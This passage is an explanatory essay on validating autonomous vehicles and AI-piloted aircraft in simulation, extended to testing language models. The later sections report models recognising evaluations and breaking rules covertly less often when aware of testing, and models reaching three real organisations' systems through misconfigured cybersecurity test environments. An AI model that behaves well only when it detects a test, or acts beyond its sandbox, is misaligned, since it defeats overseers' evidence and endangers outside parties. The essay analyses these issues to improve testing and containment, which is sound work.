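Suppose a pedestrian stands 50 metres ahead of a car that stops after 49 metres in simulation and 51 metres in reality. The coefficient is 2 ÷ 100, or 0.02, which indicates very close agreement, but the real car hits the pedestrian. Engineers should therefore also check how often the simulated and real runs give the same pass or fail result, especially near the limit.

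Small errors can also grow during a run. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on reducing the road mileage needed for validation, warns that minor inaccuracies in a model can change the outcome considerably. At 50 km/h, a simulated camera that detects a pedestrian 0.2 seconds too early gives the car almost three extra metres to stop. Recorded drives avoid some of these errors because the pictures are real. But if the manufacturer moves or replaces the camera, engineers have to alter the recordings to imitate the new view, and the alteration is itself a model that needs checking.

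Testers can mix real and simulated parts in many ways, so knowing that a test "used a real car" isn't enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues separate six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the positioning system, the brakes and steering, and the control computer. A test in which a real car brakes for a virtual pedestrian provides good evidence about the car's brakes but much weaker evidence about its cameras.

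Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving and found that 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation. But only 61, about a quarter, used measures from more than one of four groups: what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and how safe the outcome is. This is a serious weakness because a researcher can make simulated pictures look far more like real ones without learning whether the simulated car brakes when it would on the road.

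### The 2026 rules for virtual test tools

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", and manufacturers must continue to monitor and report performance after release. An earlier EU regulation on automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, also provided criteria for assessing results from virtual tools.

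The new rules have few fixed pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from service than on strict test methods. An FAA evaluator can compare a flight simulator's turning circle with a published tolerance, whereas an assessor of driving software will often have to judge whether the manufacturer chose a sensible tolerance. This flexibility suits learned software, because developers could tune a program to any fixed list of scenarios. But it also means assessors in two countries could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

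Assessors can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. A European Commission proposal for interpreting this part of the rules would allow virtual tests here too, within the tool's scope and capability (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026)). That limit is much the same as a simulator's domain of validation. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's tool, though, an error in it will affect both sets of results, so at least some of these tests should take place on a track.

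Many details are still undecided. The drafters planned to submit a guidance document in mid-September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The forum is also considering virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in its other vehicle rules. Most participants in a May workshop wanted to base these tests on the driverless rules, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points they still had to agree on. Engineers need those points settled to decide whether a simulated stop one metre short of a pedestrian counts as a pass.

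Adoption also doesn't make the rules law everywhere. The forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, the latter under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each country in that agreement starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and gives notice if it can't. The international motoring federation welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of a framework "rather than the definitive validation" of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). That description is fair, since the guidance for the rules was still in draft when the forum voted.

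### Learned pilots that changed between flights

When programmers edit ordinary code, their colleagues can see which lines changed and repeat the tests that depend on them. Retraining a neural network can change every weight in it. Teaching an agent to approach a target more gently may also change how it recovers from a dive, so the earlier test results may not hold for the retrained agent.

The US Air Force's X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft and, since an upgrade completed in 2022, can be flown by learned programs. Many of its flights supported Air Combat Evolution, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019 to develop AI pilots that people could trust. In August 2020, one of the programme's agents won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. But The Washington Times (2024) reports that nobody had yet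 trained this agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Its wins in the simulator were therefore almost no evidence of whether it could fly safely with people on board.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teams in DARPA's ACE programme tested their AI agents in software simulation, and then with the aircraft's hardware connected, before the first flights. Agents from ACE and a second programme, run by the Air Force, then made 12 flights in December 2022. ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the flights had no major issues but differed from the simulation in some ways, as he had expected.

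Shield AI, one of the developers, describes such a difference in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot and suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance. Engineers added the limit to the training. Shield AI claims that precision and safety improved immediately but gives no figures. The example is still useful because the fault was not an error in the aerodynamics. The simulator probably gave the agent no reason to approach gently, and the problem became clear when pilots experienced the approach in the aircraft.

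AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports that the engineers could switch agents in minutes, and could update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. An airliner's manufacturer could not make changes at that rate and still analyse each one before the aircraft carried passengers.

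The team could do this because it did not change the aircraft's main protection. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental program, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that all these flights therefore counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. Engineers need to prove the limits only once, rather than prove each new agent safe. This is the most useful lesson from the X-62A, and it applies to any learned system whose dangerous states engineers can measure.

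The agents flew real dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but the automatic trips act before most pilots would, so counting those trips would give better evidence of how often the agents came close to a limit.

A 2025 project called Have Remy tested a different way to handle the sim-to-real gap. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents to evade missiles in simple simulations that varied at random. For example, if engineers aren't sure whether an aircraft rolls at 180 or 220 degrees per second, they can train the agent on everything from 150 to 250 and hope the real value is in that range. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five of them flew the X-62A. Aerospace America reports that the agents mostly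 flew as expected. One agent that needed to turn left surprised its crew by banking right and pushing the nose away, which left them floating in their seats.

The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports Lockheed Martin's claim that more than 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". The participants agreed that the method worked. The claim would be stronger with a comparison of each manoeuvre in the simulator and in flight, and a count of the runs that ended because an agent exceeded its safety limits. The flights tested how well the agents handled a real aircraft, but not how they would respond to a real threat, because the missiles were simulated.

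The X-62A's tests have gradually added more real-world conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed real sensors and uncooperative opponents among what was missing in 2025. In a later series of eight flights, an agent made 27 interceptions using data from a real infrared sensor, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*.

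### A limit that takes over gradually

Safety trips switch the program off abruptly, which would be a nuisance on an aircraft that often has to fly near its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A. Suppose the aircraft must stay above 5,000 feet. The software continually calculates what would happen if it took over at that moment and flew a prepared recovery to level flight. If the lowest point of that recovery would be 5,600 feet, the margin is 600 feet. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes more of the recovery into the pilot's command. In its simplest form, the mixture is:

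command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command

Far from the limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the margin shrinks, λ rises, reaching 1 when no margin is left. The recovery then replaces the pilot's command completely.

In 14 scenarios over five flights, Singletary and colleagues had a human pilot deliberately try to break limits on height, position and g-force, and the software prevented it every time. The pilot was a reasonable substitute for a learned agent because the software can apply the same calculation to a command from either. But 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, so the mathematical guarantee matters more than the count, and it depends on how accurately the software models the aircraft. If the real aircraft loses 700 feet more than predicted in the recovery, it will descend to 4,900 feet, which is 100 feet below the limit,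 despite a calculated margin of 600 feet.

Some limits on a language model are just as measurable. A developer can cap how much an agent spends, restrict which files it opens, and require a person's approval before it sends anything. But nobody can calculate how close a model is to misleading a customer the way an aircraft's computer calculates its distance to the ground.

### When the system recognises the test

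An aircraft has no means of detecting whether it is on a test flight or carrying passengers, and engineers rely on this whenever they use a test to predict how it will perform in service. Volkswagen broke this condition by fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to US regulators in 2015. Researchers uncovered this by measuring exhaust on real roads, and more laboratory tests would not have revealed it.

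Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognise emissions tests, but language models can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. Some occasionally write in their reasoning that a task looks artificial. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that models broke rules covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a trend, and they exclude any recognition that a model doesn't put into words.

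If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testing will understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of the cases it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, the measured rate is 79.4% of 2%, or about 1.6%, which is close enough to the true rate for most purposes. If it recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

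But this calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. Tests of serious misbehaviour tend to be dramatic, so they may be the easiest to recognise. Suppose a model could gain something by cheating in 50 of 1,000 tests, and it recognises only those 50. Its overall recognition rate is 5%, but the series provides no useful evidence about cheating. A longer series doesn't help, because the bound on the failure rate after a run of successes applies only if the tests resemble conditions in service.

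Testers can hide the important cases among long periods of ordinary work, as they can with human crews. The best source of ordinary work is real use. A developer can take a recorded conversation, remove personal details and the old model's last answer, and let the new model write its own. The test then includes real typing errors, missing context and untidy files, whereas a tester would invent a neater set-up.

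Replays are probably the best available remedy, but they have several weaknesses:

- The recorded user can't react to the new answer. One reply is a fair test, but the rest of the conversation needs a simulated user. Project Bluebird's recorded air traffic has the same limitation.
- If the task involves sending email or changing files, the developer has to simulate the email system or the files, which gives the model something artificial to notice.
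- The earlier answers came from another model, and an old date or an unfamiliar style could reveal the replay.
- People asked the old model only for things it could do. A new model that can run a company's accounts will receive requests that no recording contains.

Replays can also miss rare faults. If 100,000 replays contain no serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have 300 serious faults daily. Developers therefore still need to release the model to a small group first and monitor its behavior.

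### Keeping the test contained

A pilot can crash in a flight simulator and try again unharmed. Nobody has to design this protection, because the simulator isn't connected to an aircraft. A language model that acts through software has no such natural separation. The same command can delete a test file or a real one, and only the test environment determines which.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The testers had meant the models to work only on practice targets, but the environments were misconfigured and let the models reach outside systems. Some of these evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's report. The configuration error is serious, but the delay is at least as worrying. If some of the contacts happened that early and became public only at the end of July, the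 testers either weren't watching outgoing connections closely enough or took a long time to recognise what they had seen.

This lapse resembles an accident on a weapons range more than anything in a flight simulator, so range safety is the better source of remedies. Before a series of tests begins, someone outside the test team should try to connect to outside systems from inside the test environment and confirm that every attempt fails. Outgoing connections should be blocked unless a test needs them. A separate monitor should stop the run as soon as it detects unexpected traffic, as the X-62A's safety trips disconnect an agent. The monitor should not depend on the model to detect that it has left the exercise, since a model that treats everything as a test is likely to treat a real company's computers as part of it.

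However, containment conflicts with realism. An environment with no internet, no other users and a few empty mailboxes is easy to seal but also easy to recognise as a test. Developers can reduce this conflict by copying real websites and systems into the sealed environment, at some expense. If they still have to choose, they should keep the environment sealed and accept weaker evidence, because it is wrong to put outsiders at risk for a more convincing test.

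### The case for borrowing from flight testing

Michael O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, argued in 2023 that AI developers should learn from how military test pilots reduced their risks. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, he recommends standards that take account of the human operator, tests with realistic tasks, and "envelope expansion", in which test pilots begin where they trust the design most and approach its limits in small steps. The first flight is often just a take-off, a circuit and a landing. The X-62A's team did the same in its dogfights, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally flying the two aircraft nose to nose.

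In *Stratospheric safety standards*, Ouyang describes related proposals from an MIT-led group for AI in health care. Doctors would receive thorough training in using AI tools, as pilots do with their aircraft. Staff who reported an unintentional mistake would have limited immunity from punishment. An independent body like the NTSB would examine systems that malfunction. None of these proposals needs a simulator, but they would help to catch faults that tests before release have missed.

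Envelope expansion is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Speed and height have an order, so a pilot can go 20 knots faster and stop if the controls begin to shake. Requests to a language model have no such order. A question about a medicine isn't a small step beyond one about a recipe, and a model can answer a hundred medical questions well and then give a dangerous dose with no earlier sign of trouble. O'Connor acknowledges that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions and keep changing as the system learns.

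Developers can also gradually expand what the system is allowed to do. An agent can first read a company's files, then draft changes for a person to approve, then make changes that someone can undo, and only later act alone. This works well for actions but less well for advice, because recommending a wrong dose is dangerous even if the model has no permissions.

A second objection is that a language model may be out of use within a year, before anyone has learned much from its failures. Flight simulators became trustworthy because engineers corrected them after decades of flights and accidents. One reply is that a widely used model produces more records in a day than an airline does in years, and the X-62A's engineers needed only hours to use what they had learned. This is persuasive for faults that appear quickly in the records, but much less so for slow harm, such as doctors gradually losing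 a skill, which still takes just as long to appear.

A badly trained pilot endangers one aircraft at a time, but a fault in a model is present in every copy from the day of release. Copying also makes testing more efficient, because evidence about one copy applies to all of them, unlike evidence about one crew. Whether copying helps or harms safety depends on whether testers find the fault before it causes harm. Releasing a new version to 1% of users for the first month slows deployment a little, but during that month an undiscovered fault can reach only a hundredth of the people it otherwise could.
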